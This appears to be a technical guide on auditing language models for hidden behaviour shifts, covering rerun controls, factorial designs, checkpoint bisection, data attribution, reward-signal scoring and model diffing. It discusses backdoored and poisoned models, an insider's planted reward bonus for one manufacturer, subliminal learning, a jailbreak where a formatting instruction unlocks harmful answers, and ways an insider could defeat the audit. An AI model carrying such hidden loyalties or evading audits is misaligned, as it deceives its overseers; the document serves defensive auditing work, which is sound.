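With n reruns, the p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1), however extreme the result. The minimum is 0.25 with three reruns and 0.10 with nine, and the auditor needs 19 to reach 0.05. If a shift in the opposite direction would have been equally suspicious, the p-value doubles, and the auditor needs 39 reruns to reach 0.05. The p-value depends only on how the released model ranks among the reruns, not on how far it is from them. If 19 reruns recommend Norvane between 21% and 25% of the time, a released model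 that recommends it 26% of the time has a p-value of 0.05, and so does one that recommends it 32% of the time. The advantage of using ranks is that the auditor doesn't have to assume anything about the shape of the distribution.

The calculation assumes that nobody selected the released model for its scores. A developer may well train five candidates and release the most helpful one, which could make the released model unusual for an innocent reason. In that case, the auditor should repeat the selection, so that each control is the most helpful of five. If the developer kept the four rejected candidates, they are also worth measuring, since they provide reruns without any more training.

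Testing many behaviors also produces false alarms. With 19 reruns and 100 behaviors, the released model would score highest on about five of them even if nothing were wrong. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Richter and colleagues suggest it for auditors who want to run their test on several behaviors with a separate tolerance for each. Here it would require a p-value of 0.0005 and therefore at least 1,999 reruns, which is too expensive to be practical.

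The auditor can avoid the correction by naming one behavior in advance, ideally from a complaint made before the audit, or by combining the behaviors into one score. To get the score for each of the n + 1 models, the auditor calculates how many standard deviations each behavior lies from its average across all the models, and keeps only the largest distance. Ranking the models by this score gives one p-value for all 100 behaviors, so 19 reruns are again enough to reach 0.05. But this method can miss a modest shift in a stable behavior if other behaviors vary widely.

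### How much reruns vary

The spread between reruns depends heavily on the recipe and the behavior, so the auditor can't look it up. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model with about 36 billion weights to reason in Greek, in three runs that differed only in the seed. The resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a set of reasoning questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method the researchers had measured up to then, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek almost without exception, and their typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long. The reruns were therefore adequate for judging the language of the reasoning but not for judging small changes in accuracy.

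Other measurements found less variation between runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation between reinforcement learning runs on programming problems was about half a point or less for a model with 32 billion weights, and 0.7 to 1 point for one with 7 billion. *PRIOR* (2026) reports 0.19 points when reinforcement learning started from one checkpoint and 1.08 points when it started from another, with the same training settings. The safety measures that matter in many audits can be quite noisy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model's harmfulness score after the same fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two seeds of the same recipe differed by up to 8 points in how often the model refused harmless requests. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the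 same reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on one measure of behavior, so even the direction of the effect depended on the seed.

Some of this variation comes from measurement. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), 5% to 12% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance when the same model answered them again, even at the setting where it always picks the most likely word. Chips don't repeat their arithmetic exactly, and the model that judges the answers is also inconsistent. Collecting several answers to each prompt reduces this noise but not the variation between training runs.

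Expressing the gap in standard deviations instead of ranks can work with only a few reruns, but so few runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, and the distribution may not be bell-shaped. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three models, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If they had trained only the two models that scored 76.2 and 76.4, they would have estimated 0.14 points, and the third model, which was ordinary, would have looked more than 50 standard deviations too low.

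### Changing one thing, or several

Reruns of the whole recipe can show that a model is unusual, but not which part of an update changed its behavior. The simplest way to find the cause is to start with the old recipe and add each change alone. For ten approved changes, that takes 11 recipes, including the unchanged one. This approach misses effects that appear only when two changes are combined, which may be why OpenAI's separate tests of its GPT-4o adjustments didn't predict the sycophancy. The auditor can instead start with the new recipe and remove one change at a time. But if either of two changes would cause the shift without the other, removing one makes little difference, and the auditor may wrongly rule out both.

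In a factorial design, researchers train a model for every combination of the factors they are testing. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, used one to study how models lose their safety training when developers fine-tune them on harmless tasks. After training on code, German summaries and science questions, the Mistral model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests. They tested two remedies using the same 500 safety examples. Training the model on the correct answers to those examples cut compliance to 1.0%, penalizing it for departing from the original model's outputs cut it to 46.7%, and using both remedies cut it to 7.1%.

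The correct answers lowered compliance by 68.6 points without the penalty, but by only 39.6 points with it. The 29.0-point difference is the interaction. If the two effects had added up, compliance would have been below zero, so some interaction was inevitable. A large interaction between percentages therefore doesn't prove that two inputs act on each other inside the model.

The design also included a matched control, a model that differs from another only in the feature under test. The code for the remedies grouped examples differently from the ordinary training code and made 1,032 updates per task instead of 936. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado therefore trained another model using the remedies' code with both remedies switched off, and it complied with 71.2% of harmful requests. The change in procedure made little difference here, but an auditor can't assume that it never will. For example,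 deleting the 400 Norvane answers also makes the dataset smaller, so it would be better to replace them with 400 unrelated answers in the control run. Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend placebo controls of this kind to separate the effect of a particular change from the general drift that any training causes.

The training stages also have to stay in the same order. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral on the same three tasks in six different orders, without either remedy, its final compliance with harmful requests ranged from 57.9% to 76.2%. Repeating one of these orders with three seeds gave a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

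A full factorial design quickly becomes impractical, because ten changes have 1,024 combinations. The auditor can start with a few blocks, such as all the data changes and all the reward changes, and later split whichever block matters. Every run helps estimate the effect of every block, and pooling runs can make a noisy measure usable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found one difference between training methods, of 6.9 points, that held up across 15 separately trained models even though it was smaller than the range between their three seeds. They used a permutation test, which shuffles the labels on the models to see how often chance produces so large a gap, and obtained a p-value of 0.0008.

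### Finding when the shift began

If the developer saved checkpoints, the auditor can look for when a shift began without training anything. The auditor measures B on a checkpoint from the middle of the run. If the shift is present, it began in the first half; otherwise, it began in the second. Repeating this step on the remaining half, a method called bisection, locates the change among 1,000 checkpoints with about ten measurements. The auditor can then examine the data and rewards the run was using at that point.

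Bisection assumes that a behavior stays once it appears. In one of the task orders that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried, Mistral's compliance with harmful requests rose from 52.1% to 65.4% and then 72.9% before falling to 57.9%. With a threshold of 10 points, an auditor who compared only the beginning and the end would have found no shift. It is safer to measure a few dozen evenly spaced checkpoints and use statistical change-point methods to look for jumps in the series.

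The stage at which a shift appears may also be only part of its cause. Llama 3's compliance rose to just 10.4% when science questions were the first task it was trained on, but reached 47.7% on average when they were the last. An auditor who blamed the science questions alone would have missed the contribution of the earlier tasks.

Bisection also works on a list of changes. If the new recipe contains 64 small changes and one of them causes the shift, the auditor can retrain with half of them, keep the half that produces the shift, and repeat, identifying that change in six rounds. Each round may need several runs to overcome the noise, and the method fails if the shift depends on two changes that end up in different halves.

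### A worked example

Suppose a developer approves new data and a new reward model, and the released version refuses 78% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, down from 90% for the old version. An auditor trains six models with each of the four combinations of old or new data and old or new reward model. Within each combination, the standard deviation between runs is 1 percentage point.

| Model | Average refusal rate | Change from the old recipe |
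|---|---|---|
| Old data, old reward model | 90% | – |
| New data, old reward model | 88% | −2 points |
| Old data, new reward model | 87% | −3 points |
| New data, new reward model | 84% | −6 points |
| Released model | 78% | −12 points |

The new data alone lower the refusal rate from 90% to 88%, and the new reward model alone lowers it from 90% to 87%. If these effects were additive, the full declared recipe would give 85%. It gives 84%, so the interaction is 84 − 88 − 87 + 90 = −1 point.

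Statisticians usually define a main effect as the average effect of one change over both settings of the other. The new data lower the refusal rate by 2 points with the old reward model and by 3 with the new one, so their main effect is −2.5 points. The new reward model's main effect, calculated the same way, is −3.5 points. The two main effects add up to the 6-point fall from 90% to 84%.

The estimates are not equally reliable. With six runs per combination, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.6 points, so the effects of 2 and 3 points are probably real. The standard error of the interaction is about 0.8 points, so an interaction of 1 point could easily be chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs that each recipe needs:

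n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the difference to detect, and the constants give a 90% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. When σ is 1 point, detecting a 2-point difference takes six runs per recipe. The variance of an interaction is twice as large, so detecting a 1-point interaction at the same σ would take 42 runs per recipe.

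That leaves 6 points between the declared recipe, at 84%, and the released model, at 78%. All six reruns refused more requests than the released model did, but with only six reruns the rank p-value can't go below 1/7, or about 0.14. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the p-value is about 0.003. An auditor who doesn't want to assume this could train 13 more models with the full declared recipe, for a total of 19, which would lower the minimum rank p-value to 1/20, or 0.05.

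### When the reruns don't reproduce the shift

The unexplained 6 points could come from an undeclared training input, a difference in serving, or a failure to reproduce the declared run. A serving difference is the easiest to rule out, by running the released weights on the same setup as the controls.

Reproductions can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a newer software library or a missing file. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado acknowledge that their safety examples can't be regenerated exactly, because they didn't pin the revision of the model they used as a filter. Rerunning the old recipe as well is a good check on the setup. In the example, the models from those reruns refused 90% of requests, as the old version did, so the auditor's setup can reproduce at least one model whose behavior nobody disputes. If they had refused 96%, the auditor should have suspected the setup before suspecting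 tampering.

The auditor should also check that the released model and the reruns started from the same pretrained weights. The prompts that a model fails to refuse can help identify which pretraining run it came from. Chang and colleagues used them to match each of 75 models to the other model from the same pretraining run without error, and 50 random prompts were enough to get 98% right. The models were small and had all received the same kind of post-training, so the method might not work as well after a different kind of fine-tuning.

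If the gap remains after these checks, the most likely explanation is an undeclared input, which could still be an honest mistake. The size of the gap doesn't identify the input, let alone the person who added it. To test a suspected input, the auditor can add it to the declared recipe and see whether the refusal rate falls to about 78%.

### When the reruns do reproduce the shift

Suppose instead that the reruns had refused about 78% of requests. The released model's refusal rate would then be typical of its declared recipe, and its p-value would be unremarkable. This would not rule out tampering, because the declared recipe may itself contain poisoned data. Likewise, if the Norvane engineer's 0.05 bonus is in the declared reward code, every rerun will load that code and recommend Norvane about 32% of the time.

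A successful reproduction narrows the search to the declared data, reward models, code, settings and starting weights. A factorial design can show which of these matters. The auditor then has to examine that component, for instance by retraining after removing suspect examples.

An insider could also bias the result without altering any inputs, by training many models and releasing the one that favors Norvane most. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The insider would therefore gain only about 2 points if the standard deviation is 1 point, but about 8 if it is 4.4 points. The released model would look like a chance result, so the auditor would need to know how many runs the insider had discarded.

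### Cost and smaller experiments

The worked example takes 24 training runs, or 37 with the extra reruns. These runs repeat only post-training, which takes far less computing than pretraining. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretraining a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, and today's leading models need far more. Even repeated fine-tuning can be too expensive for a small organization. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest single-run effect and about 40 for a smaller one, but they could not afford either.

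If bisection has located the start of the shift, the auditor can rerun training from the last checkpoint before it. This may take much less compute than rerunning all of training, but it leaves out variation from earlier in the run. The reruns will therefore be more alike than full reruns would, so the released model could look more unusual than it is.

Running controls on smaller models can also save money. These runs can show which inputs deserve a full-scale test, but they are an unreliable guide to the size of an effect. For example, some of the datasets Ye and colleagues built didn't have the intended effect on every model. The variation between runs on a small model also doesn't reliably predict the variation on a larger one. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the smaller model varied more between runs, so a small proxy would have exaggerated the normal spread and might have hidden a real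 anomaly. But the Greek model was larger than both and varied far more.

Training one small model per recipe is particularly risky. When Chang and colleagues used one model from each pretraining dataset to compare how often the models failed to refuse, they got the order wrong in 23.4% of comparisons. Training three base models per dataset instead of one reduced the standard error from 3.44 points to 1.99. For the same money, several small runs per recipe are probably more useful than one large run, as long as the auditor confirms the most important result at full scale.

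### Who chooses and runs the controls

Because the developer usually has to do the retraining, the people under investigation may run the controls. An insider could add the hidden input to every rerun, making the shift look like an ordinary result of the declared recipe. Adding it to only a few reruns would widen the spread of results until the released model no longer stood out. A developer that wanted to avoid embarrassment could also train 30 models and report only the 19 that looked best.

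Someone outside the team that trained the model should therefore run the controls, using copies of the files that the team can no longer change. Before the first run, the auditor should write down the behavior to measure, the threshold, the number of runs and the method of analysis, as Chang and colleagues did with their predictions. They should also pick the seeds and insist on seeing every run, including those that crashed. An auditor who can't enter the developer's data center still has to trust that the reruns used the files the developer listed, unless someone re-executes parts of those runs step by step.

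## Tracing a shift to training examples and reward signals

An auditor can use control runs to trace a shift to a particular change, such as new preference data or a new reward model. The auditor may still have many training examples to search. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 378,341 preference pairs, far too many to test each one with a separate training run. Data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a behavior, which gives the auditor a shorter list to read and test.

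### What the model would do without an example

Attribution starts from a counterfactual: what would the model do if a given example had been absent from its training? Let φ(D) be the measured behavior of a model trained on dataset D, such as how often it recommends Norvane. The influence of an example z is then

φ(D) − φ(D without z)

The obvious way to measure this is to retrain the model once for each example z, leaving that example out. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes a prohibitive amount of compute even for small models. The results can also mislead, just as they can when an auditor removes one approved change at a time. If any 100 of the 400 Norvane answers are enough to produce the whole shift, removing a single answer leaves the shift intact, so every answer gets an influence of zero.

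In datamodeling, the auditor trains models on many random subsets of the data, rather than removing examples one at a time, and fits a formula that predicts a model's behavior from the examples it was trained on. This can reveal a joint effect of the 400 answers if some subsets leave out most of them. But it requires the full training setup and thousands of runs, so with a commercial model an auditor could realistically vary only a few large blocks of data.

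Gradient methods estimate the effect of retraining from a model that already exists. A gradient lists, for every weight, how much some quantity would change if that weight rose slightly. The auditor computes one gradient for the behavior, g_φ, and one for the model's error on the training example, g_z. The classic formula, called an influence function, is

influence(z) = −g_φᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training error as the weights change. Emphasizing z slightly more in training would change the model's weights by an amount proportional to −H⁻¹g_z, and multiplying this amount by g_φ converts it into a change in behavior.

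For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 49 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out and compare the directions of the two gradients. The auditor needs the weights, the data and enough computing power to calculate a gradient for each example. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change to the data is small, which is only roughly true of language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of removing or reweighting the data.

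*Under the Influence* (2026) also warns that an example may get a high influence score because it shares something with the test question that merely tends to accompany the behavior. In a case from Kowal and colleagues, a model trained on extreme opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food. In the Norvane case, they might give high scores to any example about heat pumps, including ones that recommend a rival.

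Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, reduce this problem by collecting ten answers to each test question and weighting each answer's gradient by how far its score is from the average for that question. Features that all ten answers share, such as being in English, then largely cancel out.

Activation methods take less computation. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes a text, and the auditor can record them without calculating gradients. In a timing test on 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues needed 57 seconds for the simplest activation method and 1,161 seconds for influence functions, not counting the time to approximate H. However, an activation score only measures how closely an example resembles a behavior, and does not estimate what retraining would do.

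### Comparing directions in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used activations to trace an unexpected behavior in OLMo 2. The model's developers had first fine-tuned it on example answers and then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Xiao and Aranguri compared the checkpoints from before and after DPO.

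Take a prompt p to which the old checkpoint answers r₀ and the new one answers r₁. The method runs both answers through the old checkpoint and averages the activations at one layer over the words of each answer. Writing this average as ā(p, r), the behavior-change vector is

v_behavior = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)

For a preference pair d with prompt p_d, preferred answer r⁺ and rejected answer r⁻, the datapoint vector is

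v_d = ā(p_d, r⁺) − ā(p_d, r⁻)

DPO makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, so v_d is roughly the direction in which the pair pushes the model. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

score(d) = (v_behavior · v_d) / (‖v_behavior‖ × ‖v_d‖)

A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model in the direction its behavior changed. A score near −1 means it pushes the opposite way, and a score near 0 means the pair is unrelated to the change. This assumes that a behavior corresponds to a direction in the activations, which seems to hold for many behaviors but probably not all.

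The same scores can help find shifts that nobody thought to look for. Xiao and Aranguri took 350 random prompts from real users and 350 random preference pairs, scored every combination, and used a clustering algorithm to put similar prompts and similar pairs next to each other. Blocks of high scores showed groups of prompts whose answers had changed in the direction that a group of pairs encouraged.

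Someone still had to read the blocks to see what they were about. One was about bold type, which the new checkpoint used roughly six times as often as the old one, and another was about longer replies to greetings such as "hello". A third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the old checkpoint refused and the new one answered.

Similar blocks appeared in other random samples, so they weren't flukes. But random sampling is a poor way to find a narrow secret loyalty. If the activation condition occurs in one request out of 10,000, a sample of 500 prompts has about a 5% chance of including it.

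### Retraining without the suspect pairs

The harmful block made the new checkpoint sometimes comply with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It would refuse the same request without one. Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers to each of 120 prompts with such instructions, and the new checkpoint gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time. The old checkpoint's rate was near zero with or without the formatting instruction. Standard safety tests would miss this change because they usually present the harmful request alone.

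To find the cause, they averaged the behavior-change vectors of 150 other prompts that showed the weakness and ranked all 378,341 pairs against the average. They then removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched their labels so the rejected answer became the preferred one, and repeated DPO from the old checkpoint. For comparison, they ranked the pairs with a gradient method, with a language model that judged how toxic each answer was, and at random. The table gives the rate of harmful answers after retraining.

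| How the pairs were ranked | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradient method | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Activation method | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |

Xiao and Aranguri cut the rate by 63% when they removed 30,000 pairs chosen with the activation ranking, and by 78% when they switched them. This is good evidence that the pairs helped cause the behavior, but the 78% partly reflects the switching itself. Switching 30,000 random pairs cut the rate by 35%, perhaps because wrong labels weaken everything that DPO teaches. Switching random pairs also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to 68.5%. Compared with the random controls, removing the pairs chosen with the activation ranking cut the rate by 57%, and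 switching them cut it by 67%.

The published error margins, half a percentage point or less, account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. Removing random pairs gave results from 6.67% to 8.18%, so a difference of about one percentage point between two methods may be due to chance. The fall from 7.63% to 2.86% is too large to dismiss as chance.

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the activation method, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the toxicity judge, excluding retraining. But when Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, the gradient method and the toxicity judge both did better than the activation method, so an auditor who wants a list short enough for people to read might prefer to pay more. To use the toxicity judge, however, someone has to know what to look for.

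The study covers only preference training in one family of models. The activation method has not been tested on fine-tuning with example answers or on reinforcement learning, so it may not work as well there. The method also needs the training data and the earlier checkpoint, which few developers publish.

### If someone had planted the pairs

OLMo 2's developers built its preference data automatically, by collecting answers from 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and a random choice from the rest became the rejected one. Nobody had attacked the model, but GPT-4o sometimes graded a harmful answer above a refusal. In one pair, a user asks for a medieval British insult aimed at someone called Tobi. The preferred answer calls him "dumber than a turnip", and the rejected one declines to help. A few thousand pairs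 like this could teach a model to put style instructions ahead of caution.

If an insider had switched the labels to produce the same pairs, the attribution results would not have changed, so an auditor would have to look at how the pairs were made.

Running the grader again would be a useful test. If GPT-4o, given the same rubric, still prefers the insult, the pipeline probably produced the label without anyone altering it. If an insider flipped labels by hand, the new grades should disagree with the suspect labels far more often than with others. Graders are inconsistent when two answers are about equally good, so the suspect pairs should be compared with other pairs that have similar gaps between their grades. Disagreement on 80% of the suspect pairs and 10% of the matched ones would be hard to explain as noise. However, this test would not detect an insider who had edited the rubric,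 because the new grades would rely on the edited version.

The auditor could also check whether the suspect pairs cluster by source or upload time. In OLMo 2 the contamination was spread widely. About 0.8% of all preferred answers were among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, and for the most over-represented source model the figure was only 1.9%. If nearly all the suspect pairs had come from one upload on one evening, that would look more suspicious. The check wouldn't prove much either way, since contractors also deliver data in batches and a careful insider would spread the pairs out.

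Clustering by source can at least help repair the model. When Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair that contained an answer from any of four over-represented models, the rate of harmful answers fell to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on how they chose the four. In the best case, this removed at least a quarter of the data, and they report no control that removed as many pairs at random.

### Scoring paired answers under each reward signal

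Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of example answers, so there may be no suspect example to find. Investigators can instead take pairs of answers to the same request that differ in the suspect feature, and score both answers under every reward signal. If one signal consistently scores the answers with the feature higher, it is a likely cause. OpenAI found the reward behind the goblins this way, using answers the model had already written during training.

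Answers from training rarely differ in just one respect. An answer that mentions goblins may also be funnier or longer, and the signal may be rewarding the humor or length instead. Investigators can have a language model rewrite each answer to change only the suspect feature, but *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows that this introduces errors because the model also tidies up other things.

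In a demonstration with film reviews, researchers added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, then tested whether the first letter affected a reward model's scores, which it shouldn't. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and the score rose to −5.6, which suggested that the reward model penalized reviews beginning with a vowel. But GPT-4o had also fixed the typos. When it rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6.

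The solution is to compare the two rewritten versions and ignore the original. For an answer that had the feature to begin with, the estimated effect is

R(feature removed, then restored) − R(feature removed)

where R is the reward. GPT-4o has tidied both versions, so the effect of the tidying cancels out on average. This works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. On several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found that simple comparisons of answers with and without a feature had greatly exaggerated the effect of length. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

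In the Norvane case, paired scoring could separate two of the possible origins. The auditor changes only the manufacturer's name in one set of answers and only the details about technical support in another. Without tampering, the reward model's scores should depend on the details and hardly at all on the name. With the engineer's bonus, the name alone would add 0.05 to the score.

The auditor has to score the answers with the complete reward code, because the engineer put the bonus there and left the reward model's file untouched. Scoring with the file alone would miss the bonus. The auditor should also record each signal separately as well as the total. A total that exceeds the sum of the declared signals by exactly 0.05 whenever an answer recommends Norvane would point to an undeclared line of code, since the effect of a network's learned preference would normally vary from one answer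 to the next.

If the auditor can obtain only total rewards, variation in the reward model's response to a change of name could hide a small bonus. Suppose that this response averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 2,500 pairs, the standard error is 0.01, small enough to detect a bonus of 0.05.

Finding that a reward model favors a name doesn't explain why. An insider could have flipped the labels on its training pairs, or the raters might have honestly liked Norvane's heat pumps. The size of the preference also doesn't determine how far the language model's behavior will shift. Reber and colleagues leave that question open, but a control run without the suspect signal would answer it.

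### Persona vectors

An auditor who already knows which trait has changed can search the training data for examples that encourage it. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), finding one requires only a plain-language description of the trait. The procedure produces one group of answers that show the trait and one of answers that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

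To score a training example with request x and answer y, the auditor also has the model write its own answer, y′, before any training on the data. The score, called the projection difference, is

vᵀ [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where a(x, y) is the activation for the request and answer. A high score means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer does. Subtracting the model's answer matters because training a model to write what it would have written anyway changes very little. A faster version omits this step and so may flag examples that are harmless in practice.

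These scores require no fine-tuning, so a developer can use them to screen data before training. Kowal and colleagues tried this on a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on the whole collection raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but it also raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. When they trained on only the 5% of examples that the faster version rated safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions but only 0.8 for evil.

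Persona vectors worked less well when the training data didn't resemble the trait. For example, training on incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems can make a model more malicious in general, even though the solutions don't look malicious. In that test, the faster version sometimes failed completely to pick out the harmful examples, and gradient methods were more reliable. A preference for one manufacturer may also be harder to capture than evil or sycophancy, the two broad traits that Kowal and colleagues tested.

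The opposite mistake is to blame text that resembles the trait but doesn't cause it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced models' malicious behavior to web documents about villains and domination. Models became malicious when fine-tuned on questions and answers that a language model had written from this material, but not when fine-tuned on the documents themselves. An auditor should therefore treat a high attribution score as a reason to retrain without the example, not as a finding about what caused the shift.

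### When no example stands out

Sometimes reading the training examples won't reveal what caused a shift. In experiments on subliminal learning, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favorite animal more often, though it was fine-tuned only on lines such as "412, 533, 654".

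Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. In their experiments with open models, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

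An auditor should therefore test a model with the system prompts the developer used in training, as well as the ones customers see. The results also suggest that a developer who trains all the weights is at less risk from subliminal learning. But earlier experiments found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a sentiment they planted survived all 11 data-level defenses they tried. They recommend combining provenance records with audits of both the data and the trained model.

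Even when every training example is visibly bad, a shift may come from too many of them for a short list to explain it. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. They removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, using 12 seeds each time. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth only lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

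The ranking did contain information. When Paulo and colleagues trained on only 5% of the examples, the rate ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on which examples they chose. So an auditor who removes the top-ranked examples and sees only a small improvement shouldn't conclude that the ranking was wrong or that the data didn't contribute to the shift. Training on the top-ranked examples alone is also a useful test.

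The scores depend on the model. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between scores from different seeds of one model. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on one dataset and sometimes negative on others. This is a reason not to rank the data with a small model and apply the results to a large one. The scores also don't show why an example is influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to be more influential, but selecting examples for those qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence did.

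If no example stands out, the auditor can still test whole datasets. A control run that replaces a suspect dataset with a similar one from a trusted source will show whether the trait came from the suspect dataset. It won't show which lines carried the trait, but it may be enough to identify who supplied the data.

### From the examples to a person

Suppose attribution works perfectly, and retraining confirms that the 400 answers caused the Norvane shift. The auditor now knows which files to ask about, but not whether the product team or the engineer put the answers there.

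Attribution can even point to the wrong person. If an insider changed the run's settings to repeat the product team's answers more often, those answers would rank highest, and the people who wrote them honestly would be the first suspects. The examples themselves would be fine, so the auditor would find the change only by comparing the run's settings with the approved ones.

The same can happen when a model wrote the examples, as with the goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. The auditor should then find out which model wrote them and repeat the attribution on that model's training. Each earlier model requires its own data and checkpoints, which the developer may not have kept.

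## What comparing weights and activations can reveal

Data attribution works only if the auditor has the training data and the cause lies in it. The engineer's 0.05 bonus for Norvane was in the reward code, so no search of the training examples would find it. Model diffing instead compares the outputs, activations or weights of two versions of a model to infer what training changed. It requires no training data and may reveal changes that nobody thought to test for.

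Since any update changes a model, the auditor also needs to know how often untampered models show the same difference. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this rate.

### Comparing answers

The simplest comparison uses only what the models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent both versions of a model the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and an algorithm grouped similar differences. A language model then summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables", and a judge model checked the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. The frequency of a hypothesis is the share of prompts on which the behavior appears, and its accuracy is how often it picks out the right version on those prompts.

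Kempf and colleagues compared two revisions of Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found several undocumented differences. The preview revision used tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable one, and used equations about twice as often.

The procedure did worse on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. It reported shorter, less detailed answers and more false statements, but not the assumption about gender. A second method, which compares the features that a separate "reader" model detects in the answers, also missed the assumption. The reported differences were real but were side effects of the training. The prompts had given the model few chances to reveal its assumption, and it rarely did so even when it could.

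The same thing could easily happen with Norvane. Few ordinary prompts are about heat pumps, so an auditor who used this procedure would be more likely to discover the new version's shorter answers than its preference for a manufacturer. Using only prompts about heating would help, but the auditor would already need to suspect that the change involved heating.

### Comparing token probabilities

A model can become more inclined to use a word without ever writing it. Before choosing a token, which is a word or part of a word, the model gives every possible token a score called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores directly. For a text x and a token v, they calculate

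Δ(v, x) = logit_new(v, x) − logit_old(v, x)

The auditor runs both versions on ordinary web text and, at each position, lists the tokens whose logits rose most. The auditor then ranks the tokens by how many lists they appear on. If a model was fine-tuned on documents about baking, "cake" might appear on many of these lists, even when the text has nothing to do with food.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested Diff Mining on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. They used the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts and listed 100 tokens at each position. One model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers when the prompt contained its trigger string, and in none otherwise. Diff Mining ranked "whale" first out of 72,558 words, although none of the texts contained the trigger. Comparing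 answers to the same texts would probably have found nothing.

On models with many injected biases, Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to about a third of the biases in a single pass. That would give an auditor a useful starting point, but it would miss most of the biases.

Another experiment separated the tokens into topics, using a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments. One topic was baking, another was coding, and a third was almost entirely words in capital letters, because the training documents had capitalized headings. An auditor who didn't know about the headings might spend a long time trying to explain the third topic.

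### Comparing activations

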